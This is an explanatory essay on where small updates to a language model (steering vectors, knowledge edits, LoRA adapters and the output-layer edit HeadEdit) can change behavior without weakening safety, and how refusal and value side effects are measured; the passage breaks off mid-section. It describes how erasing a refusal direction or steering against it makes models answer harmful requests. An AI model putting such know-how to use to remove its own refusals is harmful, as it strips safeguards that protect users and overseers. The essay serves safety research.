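# Where in a language model small updates can change behavior without weakening safety

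## The places where a small update can be made, and how its side effects are measured

A large language model's behavior depends on billions of stored numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Repeating that training for every correction is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to change a finished model. A lightweight update changes few numbers compared with the full set of weights. It can make a model refuse fewer harmless questions, write in a fixed format, or give a new answer to a factual question.

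Such an update can also have side effects, which are changes in behavior that nobody intended. An update is local when it has few or none. Two kinds of side effect matter most for safety. The model may start to answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, or the values its answers express may shift, for example toward prejudice or flattery. A model processes its input in a long series of steps, and one guess is that an update near the last step is more local because few later steps are left for it to affect. Testing that guess requires some knowledge of the model's parts, the updates, and how to measure refusal and values.

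### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector's length, called the model's width, ranges from a few hundred in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A width of 4,096 is common in models with seven or eight billion weights.

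Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in OpenAI's GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, so what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

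A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, reading from the streams of earlier tokens and writing to the current one. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately, usually with a matrix that widens the vector, a nonlinear function, and a matrix that narrows it again. For the token at position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ⁺ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

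Here xᵢ is the stream as it enters the layer, and xᵢ⁺ is the stream as it leaves. The equations omit some rescaling steps, called normalization. These vectors are called activations. The model computes them again for each text, while the weights stay the same.

The unembedding matrix, U, comes after the last layer and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying it by the final activation h gives the logits, z = Uh, which are one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

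### Four kinds of update

The last place where an update can act is the unembedding matrix. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, in effect replace U with

U′ = U(I − αVVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and V holds r perpendicular directions, each as long as the model is wide. The product VVᵀh picks out the part of the final activation that lies along those directions, and α sets how much of that part to take away. The change has rank at most r, rank being the number of independent directions along which an update can act.

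Steering works further back. At a chosen layer, software adds a fixed vector v to the activation each time the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The multiplier α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the behavior the other way. In the most common method, contrastive activation addition, v is an average difference between activations. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compute it from multiple-choice prompts that differ only in the final answer letter, with one letter standing for the trait and the other for its opposite. Steering tends to work best in the middle layers. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), the best layers were at 35 to 52% of the model's depth for two Llama models and Mistral, and at 63 to 70% for Qwen2.5. *Interpretable LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (2025) reports a similar pattern for refusal, with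 the strongest effect at roughly layers 8 to 13 and weaker effects in earlier and later layers.

A knowledge edit rewrites weights so as to alter one stored fact. The best-known method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats one matrix W in an MLP block as a memory that maps keys to values, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains, and adds a rank-one matrix Δ chosen so that

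(W + Δ)k\* ≈ v\*

The key k\* is the vector that enters W when the model processes the subject of the fact, and v\* is an output that leads the model to the new answer. Each edit changes one fact in one direction, so changing the landmark the model names for Seattle does not change the city it names for the Space Needle.

The fourth kind, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, requires training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze a weight matrix W and add the product of two thin matrices:

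W′ = W + BA

The update to a d × k weight matrix W is the product BA, scaled by a constant. B is d × r and A is r × k, with r far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original, and training adjusts only A and B. Developers can then add the scaled product to W and run the model at its original speed. On GPT-3, with r = 4 and adapters on two attention matrices per layer, the file that stores the change shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

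The sizes are calculated for a width of 4,096. A rank-r adapter on one matrix has r(n_in + n_out) parameters. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) compares this count with the n_in × n_out weights of the matrix itself. For the knowledge edit, the table assumes that the MLP's hidden layer is four times as wide as the residual stream.

| Update | Where it acts | Numbers in the update | Weights in the matrix it modifies |
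|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Activations at one layer | 4,096 | none |
| Rank-one knowledge edit | One MLP matrix | 20,480 | 67.1 million |
| Rank-8 output subspace | After the last layer | 32,768 | depends on the vocabulary |
| Rank-16 adapter | One square matrix | 131,072 | 16.8 million |

The adapter is 1/128 the size of its matrix. In practice, developers adapt many matrices at once. Adapting two in each of 32 layers would bring the total to about 8.4 million numbers.

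However, an update's size is a poor guide to how widely it acts. The steering vector is the smallest of the four, but in its plain form it shifts every activation it is applied to by the same amount, whatever the text is about. The other three multiply their change by the current activation, so a text whose activations have little in common with the edit's directions gets little of the change. This makes them more selective than plain steering. Experiments are needed to measure how selective they are in a real model, because activations from unrelated texts often share directions.

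### How refusal arises, and where it sits

After only its first stage of training, a model will often give a harmful answer to a harmful request. It learns to refuse during later safety training, which *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) traces to two procedures. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system built on human judgments rates them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

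Much of what the model learns this way is how to begin an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the probabilities that models with and without safety training assigned to each token of harmful answers. These differed far more over the first few tokens than over later ones. In newer models that write out reasoning before they answer, the activation at the first reasoning token already closely predicts whether the model will refuse, according to *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026).

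Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in the residual stream. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens just after the instruction, where the model is about to answer. For every layer l and every such position i they averaged the activations over each set and subtracted:

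r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gives one candidate vector per layer and position. They tested each candidate on 64 further prompts, half of them harmful, and the refusal direction is the one that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior least.

The researchers then tested the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. Erasing it from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be dangerous. Since a single vector can switch refusal off or on, an unrelated update that happens to point along or against it is a safety concern.

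Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, that refusal has more structure than one vector can capture. They searched for refusal directions by gradient descent rather than by averaging. In every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning up to five perpendicular directions of which any positive mixture also controls refusal. They also trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the one from averaging. Removing one weakened the other in later layers, even though the two were perpendicular, because the layers in between mix them. With a stricter test, which requires that neither direction affect the other at any layer, they still found several directions that influence refusal separately.

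Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions that lack needed information, and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. Removing a direction affected the kinds of refusal differently. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests. The single refusal direction is therefore useful for increasing refusal, but measuring an update's overlap with it can miss some of the damage, because an update could overlap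 little with that direction and still weaken refusal by another route.

### Measuring refusal and values

Three rates describe refusal. The unsafe refusal rate is the share of plainly asked harmful requests that the model refuses. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, whether or not they were reworded to get past the model's training. Names vary between papers. Qi and colleagues use "attack success rate" only for tests under attack and "harmfulness rate" for plain requests. He and colleagues report the share of benign requests that the model answers, which is one minus the false refusal rate.

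On plain requests, the attack success rate is close to 100% minus the unsafe refusal rate, but the two can differ if an update has damaged the model, because it may produce gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. Li and colleagues therefore have their judge, another language model, sort answers into safe, jailbroken and incomprehensible. The choice of judge also matters. Arditi and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method cannot show whether the rest of the answer is harmful, so they added a second score from a classifier for harmful content.

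Tests of values mostly ask the model to choose or to agree. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, gather a wide set of them. For bias, the model answers multiple-choice questions that invite demographic stereotypes, and agrees or disagrees with toxic statements about groups. For moral judgement it picks the right course in short ethical dilemmas. For political views it agrees with a left-leaning or a right-leaning opinion. Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing uncritically with the user, needs free answers and a model to judge them. To sum up the side effects of an update, they take every test outside the update's target and compute

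entanglement = √( average of (score after − score before)² )

Squaring the changes keeps gains and losses from canceling out, but it also makes an improvement in honesty count the same as an equal loss. The separate scores are still needed to tell them apart.

One rate can improve while another gets much worse. In one comparison, He et al. trained an adapter on pairs of better and worse answers to make Llama-3.2-3B refuse fewer harmless requests. The share of harmless requests it answered rose from 90.8 to 99.5%, but the share of unsafe requests it complied with rose from 31.8 to 58.5%. A combined score can hide this problem. On Gemma-3-4B, the same training raised overall accuracy, which counts both kinds of request, from 65.7 to 80.0%, while compliance with unsafe requests rose from 27.3 to 34.1%. The refusal rate on unsafe requests can also mislead when reported alone, because a model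 that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Testing only plain requests can also understate the damage to safety. Li and colleagues steered the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model toward expressing self-awareness, a trait with no obvious link to harm. Its attack success rate rose from 4% to 42% with steering alone, and to 80% when they combined steering with a simple adversarial rewording. A test without rewordings would have missed about half of the increase. This case is extreme, as the shift on plain requests was typically below 15 percentage points.

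The side effects of steering also depend on its strength. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combines eleven measures of side effects into a total. For methods with an adjustable strength, this total generally grew as steering achieved more of its aim, although some weak settings improved behavior that steering did not target. The effect of strength also depends on the layer, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). As strength rises, the intended concept keeps growing in the output if the edit is at a later layer, but grows and then fades if the edit is at an earlier one. Two methods compared at only one strength each may therefore rank differently at other strengths.

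### Why a later edit might be more local

The hypothesis is that an edit late in the model has fewer side effects because less computation follows it. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) puts the reasoning into a formula. If software adds αv at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the activation at the end is

h(L) = h(ℓ) + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add when they start from the altered activation. The term αv is the edit itself. The difference between R(α) and R(0) is the reaction of the rest of the model, and it can be large and hard to predict, since attention and MLP blocks are nonlinear and, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, mix directions that began perpendicular. An edit near the top leaves few layers to react. An edit after the last layer leaves none, so its effect on the next token's logits follows from one matrix multiplication.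 He and colleagues rest part of their case for the output stage on this contrast with steering, whose changes must pass through all later layers.

Later layers do not always amplify a disturbance, though. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at a single layer changed the activations there, but the change faded within a few layers and the model behaved as before. The effect lasted to the output only when steering was applied across a range of layers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B corrected itself more visibly after steering at layer 33 than at layer 50. It suggests that an earlier edit leaves the model more computation to repair the damage. That remains a conjecture, since the experimenters chose the steering layer because it showed the behavior well. If it is right, a late edit avoids being either distorted or repaired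 by later layers.

A steering edit made at the output can still affect later computation. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) distinguishes two paths along which an edit spreads, vertically through the later layers and horizontally into future tokens. Moving the edit to the output closes only the vertical path. If the edit changes which token is picked, every layer of the model processes that token on the next step.

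The opening words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest of it is a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their harmful instructions. When they made its answers begin with a short refusal phrase and let the model write the rest, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, without any change to the weights. An edit to the unembedding matrix changes the scores of such opening words. Late edits like this can therefore change entire answers even when their direct effect is limited to one token, and only tests on complete answers to both harmful and harmless requests will show how.

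## A low-rank edit at the output layer

HeadEdit (He et al., October 2026) corrects a model at its last step. It targets mistakes that remain after safety training, such as refusing a harmless request because it sounds dangerous. He et al. assume that the final activation often already holds the information needed for the right response, but the unembedding matrix fails to turn it into the right scores. If so, changing that matrix could correct the mistake without disturbing any earlier computation.

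### Building the edit

The method starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one good and one bad. For refusals, the researchers gave the model harmless requests and kept the ones it refused, using each refusal as the bad answer. If the benchmark supplied a good answer, they used that. Otherwise, the same model wrote one after being told that the request was benign and deserved a direct answer. This stage uses no harmful requests.

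The frozen model then processes each prompt together with each of its answers, while software records the final activations. Depending on the task, the researchers keep the activation at an early token of the answer or average over a longer stretch. For pair i they compute

δᵢ = g(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) − g(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺)

where xᵢ is the prompt, yᵢ⁻ the bad answer, yᵢ⁺ the good one, and g the recorded activation. They subtract the average difference μ from every δᵢ and stack the results in a matrix with one row per pair. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, gives a ranked list of perpendicular directions. The first r of them become the columns of V, with r set to 1, 2, 4 or 8.

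Subtracting μ removes the average difference, which is the direction that contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers along. The method removes it because the average includes whatever all the bad answers share, including tone and format, while the remaining variation depends more on the prompt. But the average can also contain useful information. When the task was to avoid unnecessary tool calls, V captured only 43% of the squared length of Llama's average difference. Adding that direction back to a rank-8 V raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.8% and the share of necessary tool calls that the model still made from 94.0% to 97.5%. He et al. use this variant only for that model and task.

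When the model is in use, the edit changes the final activation h before the frozen unembedding matrix U reads it:

h′ = (I − αVVᵀ)h

With α = 1 the part of h that lies along V disappears, and with a larger α it changes sign. The resulting change in the logits is

Δz = −α(UV)(Vᵀh)

The term Vᵀh is a list of r numbers that depends on the prompt, and UV is a fixed table that maps each of those numbers to a value for every token in the vocabulary. The correction therefore varies with the prompt even though V and α stay the same, and the edit doesn't require a list of refusal words. Software can compute UV in advance, so the edit adds almost no running time. Qwen3-4B generated 28.32 tokens per second with and without it.

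In the experiments, the edit acts only on the first generated token, so it is applied at the end of the prompt, before any answer exists. V, however, comes from activations recorded inside answers. To test whether its directions carry over, the researchers trained linear classifiers on end-of-prompt activations to predict whether a task needed a tool. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the full activation scored 0.939, its projections onto eight directions from V scored 0.810, and its projections onto eight random directions scored 0.711. Random directions were much worse for controlling behavior than for prediction. Even when scaled to change the logits by the same overall amount as the directions in V, they did not improve behavior consistently on all three tasks, while the directions in V did.

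### A toy example

A toy model shows how the edit can affect a refusal. Its activations have two numbers, and its vocabulary has two tokens, "refuse" and "answer". The unembedding row for "refuse" is (1, 0), and the row for "answer" is (0, 0.5). V is the first axis and α is 0.5, so the edit halves the first number in each activation.

| Prompt | Activation before | Scores before (refuse, answer) | Activation after | Scores after (refuse, answer) |
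|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (3, 4) | 3, 2 | (1.5, 4) | 1.5, 2 |
| Harmful | (6, 4) | 6, 2 | (3, 4) | 3, 2 |

The model now answers the harmless prompt instead of refusing it, as intended. It still refuses the harmful one, but the refusal's lead over the answer falls from 4 to 1. Because the edit removes a fixed fraction of the refusal signal, the lead falls by 3 points on the harmful prompt, where the signal is stronger, and by 1.5 on the harmless one.

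The edited model would get a perfect score on a test that only counts refusals, but its smaller lead for refusal matters when conditions change. If the software samples from the softmax probabilities instead of always taking the top token, the edit raises the chance of answering the harmful prompt from 1.8% to 26.9%. A rewording that weakens the refusal signal could also make the edited model answer. At an activation of (3.5, 4), for example, the original model refuses by 3.5 to 2, while the edited one answers by 2 to 1.75.

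The example shows that the edit could weaken refusals of harmful requests but not by how much, since V may overlap little with refusal in a real model. There is evidence that refusals can depend on how the software picks tokens. Qi et al. found that Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers to their plainly asked harmful requests, but had an attack success rate of 54.9% in a test that sampled answers under varied randomness settings. He et al. always took the highest-scoring token, so their tests would detect a drop in that token's lead only where another token overtook it.

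### Refusals before and after

The main experiments used three models with three to four billion weights: Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. All three had already been through safety training. Each model had three tasks:

- In the over-refusal task, the model should answer harmless requests from the benchmark OR-Bench and refuse unsafe ones from SORRY-Bench.
- In the tool task, it should call a tool only when it cannot solve the problem alone. The test set has 2,250 problems.
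- In the factual sycophancy task, it should keep to a correct answer when the user objects without evidence or suggests a wrong one.

HeadEdit used a separate V for each model and task, and the methods it was compared with used the same pairs. CAA adds its vector at one chosen layer, at the end of the prompt and at every step of the answer. Spherical Steering follows the same schedule but rotates the activation toward the preferred direction without changing the activation's length. The training-based method, LoRA-DPO, puts rank-16 adapters on the attention and MLP matrices and trains them by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the good answer in each pair more likely relative to the bad one.

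For the over-refusal task, the table gives the percentage of harmless requests answered, then the percentage of unsafe requests refused. Higher is better for both.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 57.3 / 70.5 | 63.4 / 72.7 | 90.8 / 68.2 |
| HeadEdit | 72.2 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 72.7 | 93.1 / 68.2 |
| CAA | 70.2 / 68.2 | 61.1 / 75.0 | 99.3 / 57.4 |
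| Spherical Steering | 67.0 / 78.4 | 69.9 / 71.6 | 95.0 / 67.9 |
| LoRA-DPO | 67.9 / 75.0 | 84.7 / 65.9 | 99.5 / 41.5 |

With HeadEdit, all three models answered more of the harmless requests and refused unsafe ones at the same rate as before. CAA lowered Llama's refusal rate on unsafe requests by 10.8 points, and LoRA-DPO lowered it by 26.7 points. On Qwen, however, LoRA-DPO reduced compliance with unsafe requests from 29.5% to 25.0%. An adapter's effect on one model's safety is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another's.

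Llama already answered 90.8% of the harmless requests before any intervention. HeadEdit raised that by only 2.3 points, while CAA and LoRA-DPO each raised it by more than eight. HeadEdit's better safety record on Llama may therefore partly reflect a weaker intervention. That doesn't explain its result on Qwen, where it produced the largest gain in the table and lost no refusals of unsafe requests.

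An unchanged total can hide individual changes that cancel out. In one published example, a user asks Llama for ways to target undecided voters with AI-generated political messages. The unmodified model gives advice and the edited model refuses, so HeadEdit can evidently push toward refusal as well as away from it. He and colleagues do not report how many harmful requests the test contained, which makes small losses hard to rule out. With 200 requests, for example, a rate near 70% would have a standard error of about three percentage points.

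The overall accuracy scores for Llama are also hard to compare. HeadEdit ranks first among the methods that need no training, at 86.9%, while CAA scores 85.2%. But the scores for HeadEdit and the unmodified model are consistent with a test set of about 75% harmless requests, and those for the other methods with about 66%. If the share were 75% for every method, CAA's two rates would give it 88.8%, ahead of HeadEdit. The separate rates in the table do not depend on this mix, so they are the better basis for comparison.

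### Side effects on other behavior

On the tool task, HeadEdit did reduce necessary tool calls, which it was supposed to leave alone. The share of necessary calls made fell from 99.7% to 80.9% in Qwen, from 98.3% to 86.6% in Llama, and from 42.2% to 38.7% in Gemma. Qwen's unnecessary calls fell from 97.8% to 52.9%. Overall accuracy still rose in all three models because the edit prevented more unnecessary calls than necessary ones.

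How r and α were chosen probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks. For over-refusal, He and colleagues considered only settings that kept the unsafe refusal rate at or above its original level, and chose the one that was most accurate on a separate development set. For tool use, they maximized accuracy without this constraint. The behavior to be preserved held steady in the first task and declined in the second. HeadEdit's unchanged refusal rates therefore show that a safe setting exists and that it carried over from the development set to the test set, but not that an arbitrary edit to the unembedding matrix would be as safe.

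A second experiment is consistent with this. The researchers took the V, r and α chosen for each original model and applied them, without retuning, to the version trained with LoRA-DPO. On Qwen, unsafe compliance rose from 25.0 to 38.6%, while the share of harmless requests answered rose only from 67.9 to 71.0%. Unsafe compliance fell from 34.1 to 31.8% on Gemma and from 58.5 to 51.7% on Llama. The Qwen edit had been neutral on the original model, so developers who retrain a model would need to measure its refusals again before reusing an old edit.

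Side effects on general ability were mostly small. The sycophancy edit on Qwen raised the share of answers that resisted the user's false belief from 37.8% to 47.1%. It lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, by 5.2 points and raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.8 points. Qwen's other results on these two benchmarks changed by at most 1.1 points. The safety evidence has a larger gap. He and colleagues report refusals of unsafe requests only for the over-refusal edits, so it remains unclear whether edits against sycophancy or tool overuse also change how a model treats harmful requests.

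### Why one token can be enough

An edit to a single token can turn a whole refusal into a whole answer because safety training mostly changes how answers begin. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. Let x be a harmful request and h₁, h₂, … the tokens of a harmful answer. The probability of that answer is a product:

P(h₁, h₂, … | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, … | x, h₁)

Training can make the product tiny by lowering only the first factor. The second factor, which describes what the model does once a harmful answer has begun, can stay as high as before.

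Both stages of safety training leave refusal behavior concentrated in the opening words of an answer. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning do not naturally begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that gradients also concentrate on the opening because a base model already tends to continue an answer the way it began. After the first refusal words, the rest of the refusal is therefore already likely, which leaves little for training to change.

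Qi and colleagues measured the second factor, shallowness, by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the start of a harmful answer and checking how it continued. It produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given five tokens and in 57.0% when given 40. They then trained it further on ordinary requests and 256 examples that included refusals starting partway through a harmful answer. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%, with only a slight loss in general helpfulness, so shallowness comes from the training data and is not a fixed property of language models.

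Where alignment is shallow, the first token strongly affects the rest of the response, and the unembedding matrix produces the scores used to select that token. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) traced when refusal words become the leading prediction by applying the final unembedding matrix to activations from earlier layers. In all 17 refusals of harmful requests, "sorry" first became the top prediction at layer 22 or 23. This shows when the wording emerges, but the paper acknowledges that the decision to refuse may come earlier. The refusal directions found in the middle of models suggest that it often does.

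A model can begin its answer with a refusal and still produce harmful content later. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful data and grouped 110 harmful requests by how likely the model was to begin its answer with a refusal. Of the 32 requests where that probability was above 0.9, 22 still led to harmful content later in the answer. For such a model, a test that checks only the opening words would badly overstate its safety, and an output edit that restores only the opening refusal might do little to make it safer.

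Models that reason before answering also fit the picture less well. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that they tend to begin their reasoning with words such as "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse, and that their last layers push refusal words down the ranking in both cases. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* found that a classifier can already predict from the activation at that point whether the model will refuse, even though the wording does not show it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in many poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal stays strong during the reasoning and then drops sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. An output edit for such a model might have to act at those tokens instead. The HeadEdit tests provide little evidence on this because they capped answers in the over-refusal task at 128 tokens.

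Training can also deliberately move the decision later in the output. The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) learns to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, then its response. The effect of its safety training is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision token, so an edit to the first output token would miss that peak.

### Other updates at the output

Training the unembedding matrix alone can add refusal to a model that has none. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze every layer of the base version of Llama-2-7B and trained only an addition ΔU to its unembedding matrix. They trained the modified model to match Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, by minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the two models'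 predictions at each token. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, ΔU has about 131 million entries, or roughly 2% of the model's size, which makes it far larger than HeadEdit's update.

On 100 harmful requests, the share of answers that a judge gave the worst harmfulness score fell from 66% to 0%, matching the chat model. The share also fell in other model families, from 29% to 0% for Qwen and from 92% to 12% for Mistral, compared with 6% for Mistral's own safety-trained version. The divergence from the chat model dropped almost to zero in the first ten or so tokens of an answer and remained higher after that, as expected if most of the training had focused on the opening.

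Mathematics improved much less, with accuracy on grade-school word problems rising from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. In one example from the paper, the modified base model is asked for the total cost of some pastries. It sets out the steps in the chat model's style but adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The new output matrix could supply the layout, but the correct sum depends on computation in the frozen layers.

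A related update by Chen and colleagues can restore lost refusals. After fine-tuning had raised a chat model's rate of harmful answers from 0 to 96%, they added a linear correction that takes the model's highest logits as input and adjusts its scores. The rate fell to 8%, while accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell only from 46.6 to 45.6%. The tests used plain requests and did not measure how many harmless ones the corrected models refused, so some of the gain could come from refusing too much. If an output update can restore this much refusal, one made for another purpose could presumably remove much of it.

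A last-layer update can also act mostly on the first token, even when training doesn't target that token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a steering vector at one layer at a time. The vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed over half the gap between the base model and full training. It changed the output mostly by raising the probability of "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending that word to the prompt recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. Llama-3.1-8B behaved similarly with the word "Step", though its gain was smaller.

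In Llama, the added word even did better than the vector under greedy decoding. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which acts at every position, also disturbs later steps where it is no longer useful. HeadEdit avoids that problem by acting once. Editing the last layer also has limits. In Qwen, Sinii and colleagues got a larger improvement from a vector one layer earlier, which worked partly through the final MLP block.

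Another approach lets developers adjust how readily a model refuses. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B to begin every refusal with a special refusal token and every other answer with a response token. The training changes the whole model, but afterwards a developer can adjust refusal by changing a single threshold, T. Whenever the model gives the refusal token a probability above T, the software produces that token, and the model then usually refuses.

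Lowering T to 0.1 raised the refusal rate on unsafe requests from 99.5 to 100%, and the model also refused more of the other requests it was supposed to decline. But the false refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble ones it should refuse rose from 13.3 to 22.8%. Separate markers for different kinds of refusal worked better because each kind can have its own threshold. With T = 0.1 for only two of the five categories, refusals in those categories rose by about five and eight percentage points, while false refusals rose only from 11.6 to 11.9%.

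The markers also directly measure how far the first token determines the rest of the answer. The judge counted 29 of the 1,048 answers that began with the refusal marker as real answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the response marker as refusals. The first token and the rest of the answer disagreed in about 5% of cases. Many of the 29 were replies to requests for the model's personal opinion, in which the model first said it had none and then summarized the evidence.

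Some methods change the output probabilities during generation without changing the model's weights. A few of them protect only the opening of an answer. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) describes one that guards the first two tokens and another that guards the first five, and notes that they often need manual tuning and behave erratically on borderline prompts. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) uses a system prompt to estimate how the next-token probabilities shift toward or away from refusal, then adds or subtracts that shift depending on the request. In experiments with a fixed rule that always added or always subtracted the shift, the models refused too many harmless requests and failed to stay safe on harmful ones. HeadEdit handles the same problem through Vᵀh, which lets the size and direction of the correction vary with the prompt.

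### Is the output layer safer?

HeadEdit's refusal results suggest that the output layer is safer to edit than the middle of the model, but they do not establish it, because the methods differ in more than location. HeadEdit changes one token position, while CAA and Spherical Steering act at every step of the answer, and LoRA-DPO can alter every layer at every position. An edit that acts once has fewer chances to do damage, wherever in the model it is made. HeadEdit also rescales part of the activation, while CAA adds a fixed vector, and the two derive different directions from the same pairs.

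To make the methods more alike, He and colleagues ran one control that applied CAA to Qwen3-4B after the last layer and only at the final prompt position, with one strength for each task. The logits changed on every prompt, but no first token or complete answer did. This shows that not every sizeable change at the end of the model steers it. The control provides little evidence about safety, since an edit that changes no answers cannot cause harmful ones. A better test, which the study does not include, would apply HeadEdit's own projection at a middle layer, again at a single position, and compare refusals at equal benefit.

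HeadEdit's selection rule does not settle the matter either. The rule, which protected unsafe refusals, also applied to CAA and LoRA-DPO, yet both still refused fewer unsafe requests on Llama's test set, which counts in HeadEdit's favor, at least for Llama. On Qwen, however, Spherical Steering, which edits inside the model, raised the unsafe refusal rate from 70.5% to 78.4% while also making the model answer more harmless requests.

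There is also direct evidence that an edit can weaken refusal even when few or no layers follow it. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* steered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B against refusal at layer 27, the last or second-to-last of its 28 layers. The attack success rate on 30 harmful requests rose from about 10% to 63%. The steering vector was chosen to weaken refusal, so this result does not predict the side effects of an ordinary edit.

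HeadEdit's effect on resistance to adversarial rewording is unknown, because He and colleagues tested only plain requests. For edits in the middle of a model, adversarially reworded requests have revealed losses in safety that plain requests did not. For edits at the output, the toy example suggests measuring how far a refusal leads the alternative at the first token, before and after the edit, on requests that the model still refuses.

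## Random directions and interpretable features added to activations

When steering weakens refusals, the cause could be the meaning of the added vector or simply the disturbance from adding it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) isolated the disturbance by steering models with random vectors. They also varied the layer, which helps show whether changing activations at a later layer is safer.

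### How large the push is

At a chosen layer ℓ, the researchers first measure μ(ℓ), the average length of the activations there. They then draw a random vector, rescale it to length 1, and add it to the activation of every token in the prompt and the answer, apart from special formatting tokens:

h′ = h + c μ(ℓ) v

Multiplying by μ(ℓ) gives the added vector the same relative size at every layer, so a fixed c allows a fair comparison between layers. The February 2026 revision of the paper uses c = 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and c = 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B, both at the middle layer.

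These pushes are large. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given activation, so adding one with c = 0.75 makes the activation about √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long and turns it by about 37 degrees. With c = 0.5, it turns by about 27 degrees.

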